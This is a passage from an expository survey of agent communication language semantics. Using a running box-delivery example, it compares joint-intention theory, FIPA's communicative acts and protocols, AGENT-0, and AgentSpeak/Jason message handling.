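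If the van does not break down and B delivers the box at 11:40, B still has to tell A that it has done so. Once A believes the report, neither agent still has the goal of delivering the box, but the team lasts until A replies that it agrees. Levesque and colleagues compare this to a contract, under which a party must be ready to show the other that it has done the work. They think this requirement explains why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables.

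### The conversation for action

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had described conversations about work as a diagram in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Circles stand for the states of a conversation, and labelled arrows show who may say what next. Smith and Cohen complain that such diagrams usually come without definitions of the moves or reasons for their order. They derive the structure from what each move does to the two agents' goals:

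| Move in the diagram | Equivalent in the theory | Commitments that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A requests | request | A's weak goal |
| B promises | accept | joint persistent goal |
| B rejects | refuse | none |
| B makes a counteroffer | refuse, then inform A that B would commit to a different request | B's conditional commitment |
| A accepts the counteroffer | request for the new action | joint persistent goal |
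| B reports that the job is done | inform | both must still establish mutual belief |
| A disagrees | inform B that it is not done | joint persistent goal |
| A agrees | inform B that A believes it is done | none |
| B reneges or A withdraws | as defined above | none |

If B cannot make noon but offers two o'clock, A's "all right" is in effect a new request, to which B has already agreed. A conversation may end only when no commitments remain, so Smith and Cohen can work out which states are final, whereas the diagram only marks them. KQML's grammar of conversations has no equivalent.

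The derivation also corrects the diagram. Winograd and Flores had A withdraw explicitly after a rejection, but Smith and Cohen point out that by then A has nothing left to withdraw. The diagram also needs an arrow for a breakdown in the van example. Once B has promised, it can leave only by reporting the job done or reneging, and A can withdraw. None of these fits a breakdown, because B still wants to deliver but cannot. In the theory, reporting the breakdown is an inform with different content.

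### Standing offers and advertisements

Smith and colleagues applied the same method to offers in KAoS, an architecture for software agents. In a plain offer, B tells A that it has a persistent goal to deliver, which lasts as long as B believes that A wants the delivery. They compare this to a bystander who says "Let me help you" to someone loaded with packages and opens the door without waiting for an answer. A plain offer is enough for opening a door, but B can drop the goal without telling A, and A need not tell B if it no longer wants the delivery.

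For longer jobs, Smith and colleagues define a standing offer, in which B will have a weak goal to deliver if A informs B that A has a weak goal for B to deliver. A's reply then counts as a request, and A and B become a team once B confirms. Silence beyond a time limit counts as a refusal, so that agents need not answer junk mail. If the van fills up before A replies, B need not announce that the offer has lapsed. But if A then takes up the offer, B's commitment takes effect, and B has to tell A that the delivery is impossible.

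Smith and colleagues read KQML's advertise as a promise to perform the action whenever any agent asks, but Labrou and Finin's formula commits the sender only to processing the message. Smith and colleagues are right, though, that agents also need a way to describe their abilities without promising anything. In their own language, B can do this by informing A that it is able to deliver boxes.

### Changing one's mind

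Suppose the van is running well at eleven and the customer still needs the box, but B decides to take a better-paid job and tells A that it will not deliver. This is the "renege" arrow, and Smith and Cohen admit in a footnote that their theory gets it wrong. They would like to say that B has violated the joint goal. But a persistent goal by definition lasts until one of the listed conditions holds, so if B drops it early, B never had one. Under the theory, then, no team existed, and B broke no commitment that A could complain about.

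Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, criticises the same strictness for a single agent. Joe intends to go to Mars to get into the history books as a pioneer, but gives up when he realises how unpleasant the training would be. Cohen and Levesque's definition does not let him drop the intention, because the trip is still possible and his reason for going still holds. They could relax the definition so that Joe may give up the trip when its drawbacks become too great, but Singh replies that he would then intend something only for as long as it is useful, and an agent that weighs usefulness at every moment has no need of intentions.

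Singh proposes measuring commitment by the effort an agent is willing to spend. The agent sets this limit when it adopts the intention, according to the benefit it expects, and normally reconsiders only after exceeding the limit or running out of safe, low-effort methods. This is a more believable account of Joe. It helps A less, because Singh's commitment is internal and the agent owes it to nobody else. Smith and Cohen also cannot adopt it for private intentions and stay strict about teams, because their joint goals consist of individual goals.

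Singh raised three more technical objections in 1992, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out and try to repair:

- Cohen and Levesque assume that agents do not pursue a goal for ever. If B is never wrong about whether box 17 has arrived, and does not come to believe that delivery is impossible, it can drop the goal only when the box has arrived. It follows that the box will arrive, even if B never starts the engine. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever.
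- An agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it can only have a persistent goal to do what it believes it has not just done. So B cannot intentionally ring the customer's bell a second time. The repair is to tie each action to an expected outcome.
- An agent with two intentions has to know in advance how the steps of both plans will fit together. Creel and colleagues add a weaker kind of intention that does not require a complete plan.

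The second problem is less serious for messages than for doorbells. An attempt already includes an outcome that the sender intends, so if B did not hear A's first request, A has not yet achieved that outcome and can properly send the request again.

### The price of mutual belief

Joint goals also depend on mutual belief, which is hard to establish. In their proofs, Smith and colleagues assume that agents are sincere and that messages reliably arrive, and that both agents believe this. Without reliable delivery, no finite number of messages can establish mutual belief. If B reports the breakdown, B does not know whether A received the report. If A acknowledges the report, A does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message. Levesque and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need.

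Distrust, like a bad connection, prevents joint commitment. A's belief that B suspects it of insincerity is enough to prevent one, even if both are honest. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge this and apply it to treaties between suspicious states. The theory therefore helps companies least when their agents have little reason to trust one another, although these companies most need to know how far they can rely on an acceptance.

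Two workarounds make the requirement easier to meet. A and B can build an expiry date into the reason for the goal, so that their commitment ends when both know the date has passed. Or they can assume mutual belief unless something suggests otherwise, as Huber, Kumar and colleagues do in *Support for Groups Within A Formal Semantics for Proxy Communicative Acts*. The second approach suits working programs, but an agent may then consider itself free of the commitment when its partner has heard nothing.

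### Groups and go-betweens

A dispatcher often wants to reach several vans at once. *Semantics of Agent Communication Languages for Group Interaction* (Kumar, Huber and colleagues, 2000) extends the definitions to groups and treats a message between two agents as the special case in which each group has one member. Its definition of a request distinguishes the intended actors from everyone who receives the message, including those who only overhear it. The sender hopes that the intended actors will commit to the job and do it, but at minimum wants all recipients to believe that the sender's commitment is mutually believed.

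The sender can pick out the actors by a description, without knowing who fits it. The request applies to every agent that fits it. If A asks "every free van near the warehouse" to deliver box 17, it asks each of them to deliver the same box, so it needs a description that fits only one van. If the customer then cancels, A has to reach an agent it may not be able to name.

Huber and colleagues use these definitions to separate two ways of working through a go-between. They illustrate the difference with the Watergate affair, in which President Nixon asked his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor. Nixon wanted Richardson to do the firing and take responsibility for it, which they call PROXY. Under PROXY-WEAK, Richardson would only have had to announce that Nixon was firing the prosecutor. (Richardson resigned instead.)

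Suppose A sends the job for box 17 through a dispatcher, F. Under PROXY, F makes its own request to B and becomes committed to B's delivering the box. When the van breaks down, B has to tell F. But F had agreed only to make a request, and once A knows that F has made it, the definitions don't oblige F to tell A about the breakdown. Under PROXY-WEAK, F tells B that A is hereby making the request. If B accepts, it is committed to A and has to tell A about the breakdown.

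## FIPA's standard: informing, requesting and agreeing

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was a non-profit association registered in Geneva. In 2002 it had 56 members, all companies or universities working on software agents. That December it made its *Communicative Act Library Specification* a standard. The specification defines 22 message types and builds them all from four: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm (FIPA, 2002). An agent has to support only one of the 22, not-understood, but it must follow the library's definition of any other type it uses.

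Cohen and Levesque had argued that KQML's long list of message types contained only requests and assertions. FIPA's library nearly follows this view, since confirm and disconfirm are assertions to a hearer who already has an opinion. FIPA's logic, which comes from work by M. D. Sadek, also resembles Cohen and Levesque's. In FIPA's logic, an intention is a persistent goal that makes the agent act.

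### When an agent may send a message, and why it would

Each definition gives the feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent may send the message, and the rational effect (RE), which is the result an agent would send it to achieve. Some preconditions concern the sender's ability. For example, B cannot sincerely assert that box 17 is in stock unless B believes it. Others concern relevance, since B has no reason to tell A what A already knows.

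FIPA also recognises an attitude weaker than belief. An agent is "uncertain" about p, in FIPA's special sense, if it does not believe p but thinks p more likely than not. Two abbreviations keep the formulas short:

```
View(R, p)    R believes p or believes not-p, or thinks
              one of them more likely than the other
Done(a, q)    action a has just happened, and q was true
              just before it   (Done(a) if q doesn't matter)
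```

With S as the sender and R as the receiver, the definition of inform is:

```
inform(S, R, p)
  FP:  Bel(S, p) and not Bel(S, View(R, p))
  RE:  Bel(R, p)
```

The sender of an inform believes the content and does not think that the receiver has a view on it. Unlike KQML's tell, an inform needs no earlier question. If B knows that A already thinks the box is probably there, B should use confirm. If A thinks the box is there and B knows it is gone, B should use disconfirm. These rules keep the types from overlapping, but B has to check its beliefs about A's beliefs before it can choose a message type, even for a simple fact.

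The rational effect is not guaranteed. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to hold a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He can assume that she now knows what he wants to find out, but not that she will tell him, because she is independent and may be busy. Under FIPA's general rules about agents, an agent that observes a message should believe that the sender intends its rational effect, and may believe that the sender's preconditions hold, apart from any that refer to time. So when B informs A that box 17 is in stock, A may conclude that B believes this and wants A to believe it too. Whether A believes it depends on how far A trusts B's sincerity and reliability.

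### Asking as a kind of requesting

```
request(S, R, a)
  FP:  the preconditions of a that concern S's own attitudes,
       and Bel(S, R is the agent of a),
       and not Bel(S, Int(R, Done(a)))
  RE:  Done(a)
```

Under the main text, A may request the delivery if it believes that B would be the one to carry it out and does not believe that B already intends to. In the annex on the formal model, the last condition is Bel(S, not PGoal(R, Done(a))), so A must believe that B does not have the delivery as a persistent goal. If A knows nothing about B's plans, it may send the request under the main text but not under the annex. FIPA describes the annex as containing nothing new, but a programmer has to choose between the two conditions.

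The rational effect of the request is the delivery itself, whereas in Cohen and Perrault's version the hearer only learns what the speaker wants. But the effect is not guaranteed, so B is in much the same position as that hearer. It may believe that A intends it to deliver box 17, but nothing in the definition requires it to deliver the box or even to reply. FIPA modelled its language on Arcol. The Arcol developers' submission, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, offered three "cooperative reaction protocols" to fill this gap, as separate components alongside the language. The 2002 library does not contain them.

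A question is a request for a message:

```
query-if(S, R, p)  =  request(S, R, inform-if(R, S, p))
  FP:  not View(S, p)
       and not Bel(S, Int(R, Done(inform-if(R, S, p))))
  RE:  Done(inform(R, S, p)) or Done(inform(R, S, not-p))
```

Here inform-if stands for a choice between informing A that the box is in stock and informing A that it is not. The standard includes this act, which Cohen and Perrault described as informing *whether*. B's eventual reply is an ordinary inform. Because a question is a request, B has no more duty to answer it than to deliver a box when asked.

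A must also have no view on the matter before it sends a query-if. If yesterday's stock list leads A to think that box 17 is probably there, A may not send a query-if and has to request that B confirm or disconfirm this instead. The annex defines this second kind of question, but the library has no type name for it.

### Agreeing, refusing and cancelling

By coincidence, FIPA illustrates agreement with a delivery. One agent requests another to take "box017" to a certain location, and the other agrees but gives the job low priority. The definitions of agree, refuse and cancel all reduce to assertions:

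```
agree(S, R, a, q)    =  inform(S, R, Int(S, Done(a, q)))

refuse(S, R, a, q)   =  disconfirm(S, R, a is feasible), then
                        inform(S, R, q and not Done(a)
                                     and not Int(S, Done(a)))

cancel(S, R, a)      =  disconfirm(S, R, Int(S, Done(a)))

In agree and refuse, S is the agent of a; in cancel, R is.
```

An agree from B therefore means "I intend to deliver box 17, with q true just before I do". The condition q might be that the customer has paid or, as in FIPA's example, might record the job's priority. In Searle's terms an acceptance would normally be a commissive, but FIPA's definition makes it an assertive about the speaker's own mind. The formula doesn't make A a creditor. It would apply equally if B sent the same report to a bystander, C, and nobody would think that B owed C a delivery.

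B's agree message still has some content, because FIPA's intention, like Cohen and Levesque's, rules out dropping the job for a better-paid one. If B drops it anyway, its agree was insincere. But Smith and Cohen's acceptance also gives B the goal of telling A if the van breaks down, and FIPA's intention includes no such goal. FIPA's library has a message type for this, called failure. B can use it to inform A that it tried to deliver, that delivery had been feasible, and that it has not delivered and no longer intends to, but the definition of agree does not oblige B to send it.

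FIPA's refuse is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. B can refuse only if it believes that the delivery is not feasible and that A thinks it is feasible, or probably feasible. FIPA's example is a ticket agent that turns down a booking because the customer's account is short of funds. If B's van is empty and B does not want the job, B cannot properly refuse and can only inform A that it does not intend to deliver. KQML's sorry and Smith and Cohen's refusal both cover that case. FIPA itself departs from its definition when explaining inform-if, where an agent sends a refuse if it is unwilling to let the other party know the answer.

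A uses cancel to tell B that it no longer intends B to deliver the box, but this does not ask B to stop. If A wants the van to turn round, it has to send a separate request, which FIPA says B is also "free to ignore". Cancel does not release B from any obligation, because B had none to A. Taken literally, it does not even end B's own intention to deliver. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal could depend on a reason, such as A's wanting the delivery, but FIPA's summary of its version mentions only achievement and impossibility as grounds for dropping the goal.

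FIPA states the receiver's duties most strongly in its description of request-when, which A might use to have box 17 delivered as soon as the customer has paid. B should either refuse to "take on the commitment" or arrange for the delivery. The commitment then lasts until B has acted on the condition, A cancels, or B decides that it can no longer honour the commitment, in which case B should send a refuse. This is nearly a social commitment, with B as the debtor and A as the creditor who can release B. But the formula below this description is only an inform, telling B that A intends B to deliver once B believes that the customer has paid. KQML's advertise has the same mismatch between prose and formula.

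### Finding a van

The library has no advertise type. Instead, B advertises by sending a request to a directory facilitator, a kind of yellow pages, to register a description of its services. FIPA's *Agent Management Specification* (2001) requires every agent platform to have at least one. Registration implies "no intended future commitment or obligation", and an agent may refuse to provide a service that it has registered. If A's job arrives when the van is full, B can turn it down without breaking a commitment.

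The directory commits to more than B does. It must try to keep its list accurate, complete and up to date, and give the information to all authorised agents without discrimination. FIPA describes this as a commitment to broker information about an agent, which ends when the agent deregisters. But the directory does not guarantee that what agents register is true, so if B has no van, A has no complaint against the directory either. A can also ask B directly what services it offers, using query-ref, the message type for questions answered with a name or a value instead of a yes or no.

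A can have a go-between, F, do the searching by sending it a proxy message, which contains a description of the agents to look for, a message for them and a condition, such as a maximum number of agents. F selects the agents that fit and sends them the inner message under its own name. Since F is the sender, it must satisfy the inner message's preconditions, so it can inform them that box 17 is in stock only if it believes this itself. FIPA calls this strong proxying. In weak proxying, F informs the agents only that A intends to inform them that the box is in stock. F need not believe this itself, just as a KQML facilitator need not believe an answer it forwards.

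If the inner message is a request to deliver box 17, strong proxying makes F the requester. B may conclude that F intends the delivery, and if B replies with an agree, it tells F that it intends to deliver the box. Under the brokering protocol, F records who asked and forwards the reply, while under recruiting, a reply-to field directs B's answer straight to A. F has no duty to do any of this, because a proxy message is formally an inform in which A tells F what A intends F to do.

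Propagate sends a message along a chain of agents. A performs the inner act towards F and wants F to pass the whole propagate message on to further agents. Each of them becomes the sender in turn, until the message reaches a limit such as five hops. FIPA designed propagate for searches that spread from one broker to the next, and its example is a search for video servers with science-fiction programmes. It would be a bad way to assign a single delivery, because every van in the chain could receive a request for the same box.

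### Box 17 goes out to tender

A wants the delivery done cheaply, so it uses the contract net, a bidding procedure that Reid Smith published in 1980 and FIPA later adopted. A manager calls for proposals, bidders reply, and the manager awards the job to whichever bid suits it best. Two of FIPA's types, cfp (call for proposals) and propose, serve this purpose, together with accept-proposal:

```
cfp(S, R, a, q(x))
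    =  query-ref(S, R, the x for which
         Int(S, Done(a, q(x)))  ⇒  Int(R, Done(a, q(x))))

propose(S, R, a, q)
    =  inform(S, R, Int(R, Done(a, q))  ⇒  Int(S, Done(a, q)))

accept-proposal(S, R, a, q)
    =  inform(S, R, Int(S, Done(a, q)))

In propose, S is the agent of a; in the other two, R is.
```

In words, A's cfp is the question "At what fee would you intend to deliver, if I intended you to?" B's proposal is "If you intend me to deliver at this fee, I intend to", and A's acceptance is "I do intend it". The acceptance has the same form as an agree, except that the agent reporting the intention won't be doing the work.

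Agent A checks that the box is there before it calls for bids. Leaving out routine fields and shortening agent identifiers to names, the whole exchange might run as follows.

```
(query-if
  :sender A  :receiver B  :reply-with q1
  :content "((in-stock box17))")

(inform
  :sender B  :receiver A  :in-reply-to q1
  :content "((in-stock box17))")

(cfp
  :sender A  :receiver B  :reply-with call1
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
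  :content "((action B (deliver box17 noon))
             (any ?x (and (= (fee box17) ?x) (< ?x 20))))")

(propose
  :sender B  :receiver A  :in-reply-to call1  :reply-with bid1
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :content "((action B (deliver box17 noon))
             (= (any ?x (and (= (fee box17) ?x) (< ?x 20))) 12))")

(accept-proposal
  :sender A  :receiver B  :in-reply-to bid1
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
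  :content "((action B (deliver box17 noon))
             (= (any ?x (and (= (fee box17) ?x) (< ?x 20))) 12))")
```

A sends a similar call to the other vans, and sends reject-proposal to those whose bids it turns down. B does not need to agree after the acceptance, because its intention follows from the messages:

1. B is sincere, so when it proposes a fee of 12, it believes that if A intends the delivery at 12, B intends it too.
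2. A accepts, which informs B that A does intend the delivery at 12.
3. If B trusts A, B believes this, and therefore also believes that B itself intends to deliver.
4. In FIPA's logic agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so B does intend to deliver.

Smith and Cohen's theorem about request and acceptance is similar, but it concludes that two agents must each tell the other when something changes, whereas this derivation establishes only that one agent has a private intention.

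It also assumes that B's conditional is still true when the acceptance arrives. FIPA explains that the proposer *will* adopt the intention once the other agent has reported its own, but the formula is weaker because it has no future tense. If ⇒ is the ordinary arrow of logic, the conditional is true whenever its first half is false, and the first half is false while A is still comparing bids, since A does not yet intend B to deliver at 12. So the formula does not determine what B will do later, and B could sell the last space in its van before A accepts without having reported anything false.

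### Duties in the protocols

FIPA's interaction protocols, which set the order of messages in an exchange, fill some of these gaps. Under the contract net's written rules, a proposal binds the bidder once the manager accepts it. The *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002) sets out what the recipient, B, must do after a plain request. If B decides against the job, it sends a refuse. If it takes the job, it sends an agree unless the circumstances make one unnecessary, for example because the job is quick. Once it has agreed, B must send either a failure or a message that the job is done, with or without details of the result.

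If the van breaks down at 11:15, B has to report it because the protocol requires a report, not because of the meaning of agree. An outsider who reads the messages can check whether the report came. But the report has no deadline, so at one o'clock A cannot prove that a silent B has broken the rule.

The protocol also gives B a larger part in cancelling than the library does. When A cancels, the two sides should end the exchange in a way that both accept, and B must reply either that the exchange has ended or that the cancellation failed. A not-understood message may also end the exchange, and any commitments made during it may then be "null and void". The message definitions never create such commitments, so the protocol seems to rely on an everyday understanding of agreement here. FIPA doesn't cover the hard cases, including what happens to an action already under way when A cancels it.

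### Sincerity, and who can check it

All of these definitions assume honest agents. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it leaves such cases outside the standard. This is reasonable for programs within one company but not for a market of competing vans, where a van could win a job by reporting intentions it does not have. If B sends an agree message with no plan to deliver, it violates the standard, but one could tell only by inspecting B's internal state.

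Pitt and Mamdani (1999) criticise definitions of this kind in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*. They argue that mental attitudes are fundamentally limited as a way of giving messages a meaning that all agents share, and they define a general framework for that meaning in terms of protocols instead. Beliefs and intentions have the smaller role of connecting what an agent thinks about a message's content with what it does in response. On this approach, B's attitudes help to explain why it answers A's request with a refuse, but the protocol makes a refuse a proper answer. Pitt's later paper, *Constitutive Rules for Agent Communication Languages*, takes up Searle's view that speaking a language means following conventional rules, and argues that such rules also have computational advantages over intentional states.

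Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asks how anyone could show that a given program conforms to such a standard. Checking the syntax is trivial, but the definition of inform also requires the program to believe the content of every inform it sends. Checking this resembles ordinary program verification, except that one has to know which states of the program count as believing something. Wooldridge argues that nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's beliefs and intentions to arbitrary programs, so nobody could verify that a program conformed.

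Wooldridge's remedy is to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that any program has. A program's local state consists of the values in its memory and its place in the code. It knows p if p is true at every moment of the run when its local state is the same as now. An agent may then send an inform only if it knows the content. In his example, a program sets x to 5 and undertakes not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, then makes the announcement. At that point x is 7, and a program knows the values of its own variables, so the announcement conforms. Wooldridge reports that he can prove with standard techniques that the whole program conforms.

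This rule is harder to follow in a warehouse, where B's stock records can be out of date. B may believe that box 17 is on the shelf without knowing it in this sense, and its inform would then violate the rule. The same problem affects "commit", a type that Wooldridge adds because neither KQML nor FIPA had one that commits the sender to a course of action. To commit to delivering box 17 before noon, B must know that it will do so. Knowledge in this logic is always true, so an agent cannot properly commit and then fail, and a van that might break down could not commit to a delivery at all. Wooldridge offers the language only as a proof of concept.

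FIPA presents its mental model as a way to define what messages mean, not as a design for agents. It notes that an intention can exist implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions of a simple Java program. A developer can therefore follow the standard without explicitly representing mental states in the software. But this makes conformance harder to test, because almost any program state might count as an intention. The 2002 standard describes conformance testing as an unsolved problem and leaves it to future work.

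Even Wooldridge's method needs the programs' code, which a delivery company is unlikely to give its customers. Singh instead proposed giving messages a public meaning that an outsider can check without looking inside the agents.

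## AgentSpeak and Jason: message types as program steps

Anyone checking a program against FIPA's definitions must first decide which of the program's states count as beliefs and intentions. A programming language can settle this in advance by having every agent keep its beliefs in one list and its intentions in another. The definition of a message type can then state which entries the receiving program adds or removes.

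### AGENT-0

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) describes AGENT-0, an early language of this kind. Its three message types are INFORM, REQUEST and UNREQUEST, which cancels a request. At regular intervals, each agent reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. Shoham calls the agents "completely gullible", because they believe every fact they receive and delete any belief that contradicts it.

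A request has no effect unless one of the receiver's commitment rules covers it. The van's programmer might write this rule, in which the B on the second line stands for "believes":

```
(COMMIT (?a REQUEST ?action)
        (B (now (customer ?a)))
        (?a ?action))
```

When an agent that the van believes is a customer requests an action, the van commits itself to that agent to do it, provided the interpreter finds that the van is capable of the action and has no commitment to refrain from it. The interpreter then stores the action with the customer's name. This record resembles a social commitment with a named creditor, but it is kept inside the van's program. In Shoham's example, an airline passenger called Smith requests a boarding pass and has to send a separate query to find out whether the airline has committed itself. It has not, so Smith tries another flight.

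If the van's beliefs change so that it can no longer perform an action, the interpreter deletes the commitment. Shoham recommends that the agent inform the other party immediately, but AGENT-0 does not enforce this. Agents can commit only to actions they can execute directly, not to results that require planning. A could ask B for a particular manoeuvre at 9:40, but could not ask B to get box 17 to the customer's door and work out the steps itself.

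### Inside an AgentSpeak agent

AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996, lets agents pursue goals. The programmer gives each agent some initial beliefs, such as `van_free`, and a library of plans. B might have this plan:

```
+!delivered(Box, T) : van_free
   <- load(Box);
      drive(customer);
      unload(Box).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve, and the plus sign means the agent has just acquired that goal. The context comes after the colon and must follow from B's beliefs when B chooses the plan. The body lists the steps, which can include further goals. Words that start with a capital letter are variables, so agents A and B appear in code as `a` and `b`. Programmers write the plans beforehand because working them out from scratch takes too much computation for an agent that has to act quickly.

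New beliefs and goals produce events, which wait until the agent selects them. The agent looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and whose context holds, and chooses one. The chosen plan becomes a new intention, or goes on top of an existing intention if it serves a goal within another plan. An intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of partly executed plans, without Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal. A programmer can check whether B intends to deliver box 17 by looking at B's list of intentions.

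### What the receiver does with each message

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defines message types for AgentSpeak, most of them adapted from KQML. Most of its rules concern the receiver, and none places a condition on what the sender believes, so B can tell A that box 17 is in stock without believing it. In AGENT-0, by contrast, an agent can commit to informing others only of facts it believes.

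The receiver takes a message from its inbox and applies an acceptance test, SocAcc, to the sender, the type and the content. If the message passes, the receiver does the following:

| Message from S | What the receiver does |
|---|---|
| tell p | adds p to its beliefs with S as a source, and adds the event +p |
| untell p | removes S as a source of p, deletes p if no source is left, and adds the event -p |
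| achieve g | adds the event +!g |
| unachieve g | adds the event -!g |
| askIf p | replies with tell p if p follows from its beliefs, otherwise with untell p |
| askAll p | replies with every belief that matches p, or with untell p if there are none |
| tellHow | adds the enclosed plans to its library |
| untellHow | deletes the enclosed plans from its library |
| askHow | replies with its plans for a given event, if it has any |

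Each entry stands for a formal rule with conditions above a line and changes below it. For achieve, the rule amounts to this:

```
the selected message is (S, achieve, g)
SocAcc(S, achieve, g) is true
----------------------------------------
remove the message from the inbox
add +!g to the events, as a new event
   that belongs to no existing intention
```

The programmer writes the acceptance test. Vieira and colleagues compare it to CAUSE-TO-WANT in Cohen and Perrault's planner, because it connects the message with the effect the sender hopes for. For an achieve, the test would normally check whether the sender has power over the receiver, or whether the receiver wants to help. In their example, a firefighting robot would probably check rank before accepting its commander's order to move. B can use the test to reject messages from strangers, but a check for whether the van is full belongs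 in a plan's context.

If a message fails the test, the receiver deletes it without replying, so the sender gets no refusal such as KQML's sorry or FIPA's refuse. This is a particular problem for questions, because an agent that sends one suspends the intention it was working on until a reply comes. If B rejects A's question about box 17, that intention may never resume, although A can carry on with others. Even if B is willing to answer, it may take a while. An agent replies automatically once it accepts a question, so Vieira and colleagues advise programmers to have a busy agent leave questions in its inbox.

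### Box 17 in the event queue

Suppose A has this plan for new orders:

```
+order(Box) : true
   <- .send(b, askIf, in_stock(Box));
      ?in_stock(Box)[b];
      .send(b, achieve, delivered(Box, noon)).
```

The line with the question mark tests whether A has a belief that the box is in stock, with B as a source. A needs this test because B's reply goes into A's belief base, not directly into the plan. If B answers with an untell, the test fails and A does not send the job. If B has the box and a free van, the exchange changes the two programs as follows:

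| Step | Beliefs | Events | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the question | | | A suspends its order plan |
| B replies with a tell | B already has in_stock(box17) | | |
| A processes the reply | A adds in_stock(box17)[b] | A adds +in_stock(box17)[b] | A resumes its order plan |
| A sends the achieve | | | A's order plan ends |
| B accepts the achieve | | B adds +!delivered(box17, noon) | |
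| B selects the event | B finds van_free | B removes the event | B adds its delivery plan |
| B loads, drives and unloads | | | B's delivery plan ends |

A's order plan ends when A sends the achieve message, before B has read it. B's plan ends after its last action, and B does not report back to A.

### What B said and what A saw

The label in `in_stock(box17)[b]` records that A got this belief from B. Other labels mark what an agent has perceived (`percept`) and what it has noted for itself (`self`). If A then sees the box on the shelf, the entry becomes `in_stock(box17)[b, percept]`. If B later sends an untell, A removes B's label but keeps the belief, because A also saw the box.

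When a plan tests a belief, the stored entry must have every label that the test names. With only B's word for box 17, A gets these results:

| Test in A's plan | Result |
|---|---|
| in_stock(box17) | succeeds |
| in_stock(box17)[b] | succeeds |
| in_stock(box17)[percept] | fails, because A has not seen the box |
| in_stock(box17)[b, c] | fails, because C has not confirmed it |

A programmer can therefore require A to see the box, or require two witnesses. But a plan that leaves out the label doesn't distinguish reports from observations, so it treats B's report as fact. AgentSpeak also leaves programmers to handle contradictions. In Jason, the main AgentSpeak platform, A can store B's report that the box is there alongside C's report that it is not, whereas an AGENT-0 agent would keep only the latest.

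B's label shows that B sent the message, but not that B believed it. In AgentSpeak, once A accepts B's tell, the content becomes one of A's own beliefs. *Communication in Goal Oriented Agents* (De Vries, 2010) separates the two agents' views further in a language called GOAL. In GOAL, a message updates the receiver's model of the sender's beliefs and goals, which the receiver can reason about separately from its own beliefs.

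Labels also provide a limited substitute for the mutual belief that joint intentions require. Vieira and colleagues give two agents, A and B, a small set of plans for sharing a belief p. A notes p for itself, tells B, and then sends an achieve message asking B to do the same. Once B has done so, each agent has p with its own label and the other's. Vieira and colleagues prove that the agents will reach this state if they accept each other's messages and eventually handle every event and intention, though a plan that deletes p in the meantime could still prevent it. The plans produce only two levels of belief, not full mutual belief.

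### Achieve: a goal without a report

An achieve message that passes the acceptance test creates an event for B, which becomes an intention only if B has a suitable plan. If the van is full, `van_free` is not among B's beliefs, so the delivery plan does not apply. Under the 2007 rules, B then drops the event and A receives no message. The same happens if B has no delivery plan.

If B does have a plan, that plan determines what B counts as delivering the box. Suppose its library contains only this one:

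```
+!delivered(Box, T) : true
   <- print_label(Box).
```

B would print a label, finish the plan and remove the intention. The rules do not check whether the box has reached the customer. They also do not enforce the deadline, since noon is only a value that the plan may or may not use. Even B's sensible delivery plan does not use it, so B could set off at three in the afternoon.

Jason has some remedies, but B's programmer has to choose to use them. The release notes for Jason (2024) list goal patterns added in 2006, including one for declarative goals, where a plan succeeds only if the agent believes afterwards that it has reached the goal. In 2013 Jason also gained deadlines for goals within a plan, with a failure event if the agent misses one.

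Vieira and colleagues argue that an agent that accepts such messages keeps its autonomy, because its behaviour still depends on its plans, which can include dropping the goal or telling the sender that it will not adopt it. As a result, A cannot infer from the message type what B will do.

For senders that want reassurance, Vieira and colleagues show how to program it. A puts the delivery inside a larger goal, `doAndFeedbackTo`, which B handles with two plans. Here `can_take` stands for whatever conditions B's programmer chooses:

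```
+!doAndFeedbackTo(G, A) : can_take(G)
   <- .send(A, tell, agreedToDo(G));
      !G;
      .send(A, tell, finishedDoing(G)).

+!doAndFeedbackTo(G, A) : not can_take(G)
   <- .send(A, tell, cannotDo(G)).
```

A has a plan for telling B that it should have finished by now, which A uses if it still needs the delivery and B has agreed but not reported finishing. B's agreement is an ordinary tell, as FIPA's agree is an ordinary inform. Vieira and colleagues leave commissive message types for future work. The arrangement also works only if both programmers use the same names, since a van without these plans cannot handle the goal `doAndFeedbackTo`.

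Suppose the van breaks down at 11:15. The first plan fails at its second step, so B never reaches the third, and A has an agreement but no further news. B's programmer can add a contingency plan, which has a minus sign in its trigger and runs when the goal fails:

```
-!doAndFeedbackTo(G, A) : true
   <- .send(A, tell, cannotDo(G)).
```

The 2007 rules leave out plan failure, which Bordini and Hübner formalise in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*. According to Jason's FAQ, if a plan fails and no contingency plan covers it, the platform discards the intention and prints a warning to the console. A developer watching the console would see the warning, but A would not.

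A change to Jason in 2020 made it easier to guarantee that an agent reports a failure. Suppose B's contingency plan for the delivery itself is to call a mechanic, and the mechanic does not come. Before the change, a failure inside a contingency plan deleted the whole intention, so B would never have reached the plan for telling A. Now the failure passes down the stack to the next goal that has a contingency plan, and B sends `cannotDo`.

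In *Jason+BSPL*, Baldoni, Christie and colleagues criticise writing a separate handler for each incoming message. Messages in an exchange depend on one another, so the programmer has to reconstruct the state of the conversation in several places. In the van example, A needs separate notes that it has delegated the job, that B has agreed and that B has finished, and has to clear them all before sending the next order. Baldoni and colleagues add explicit protocols to Jason to handle part of this work.

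### Handing over a method

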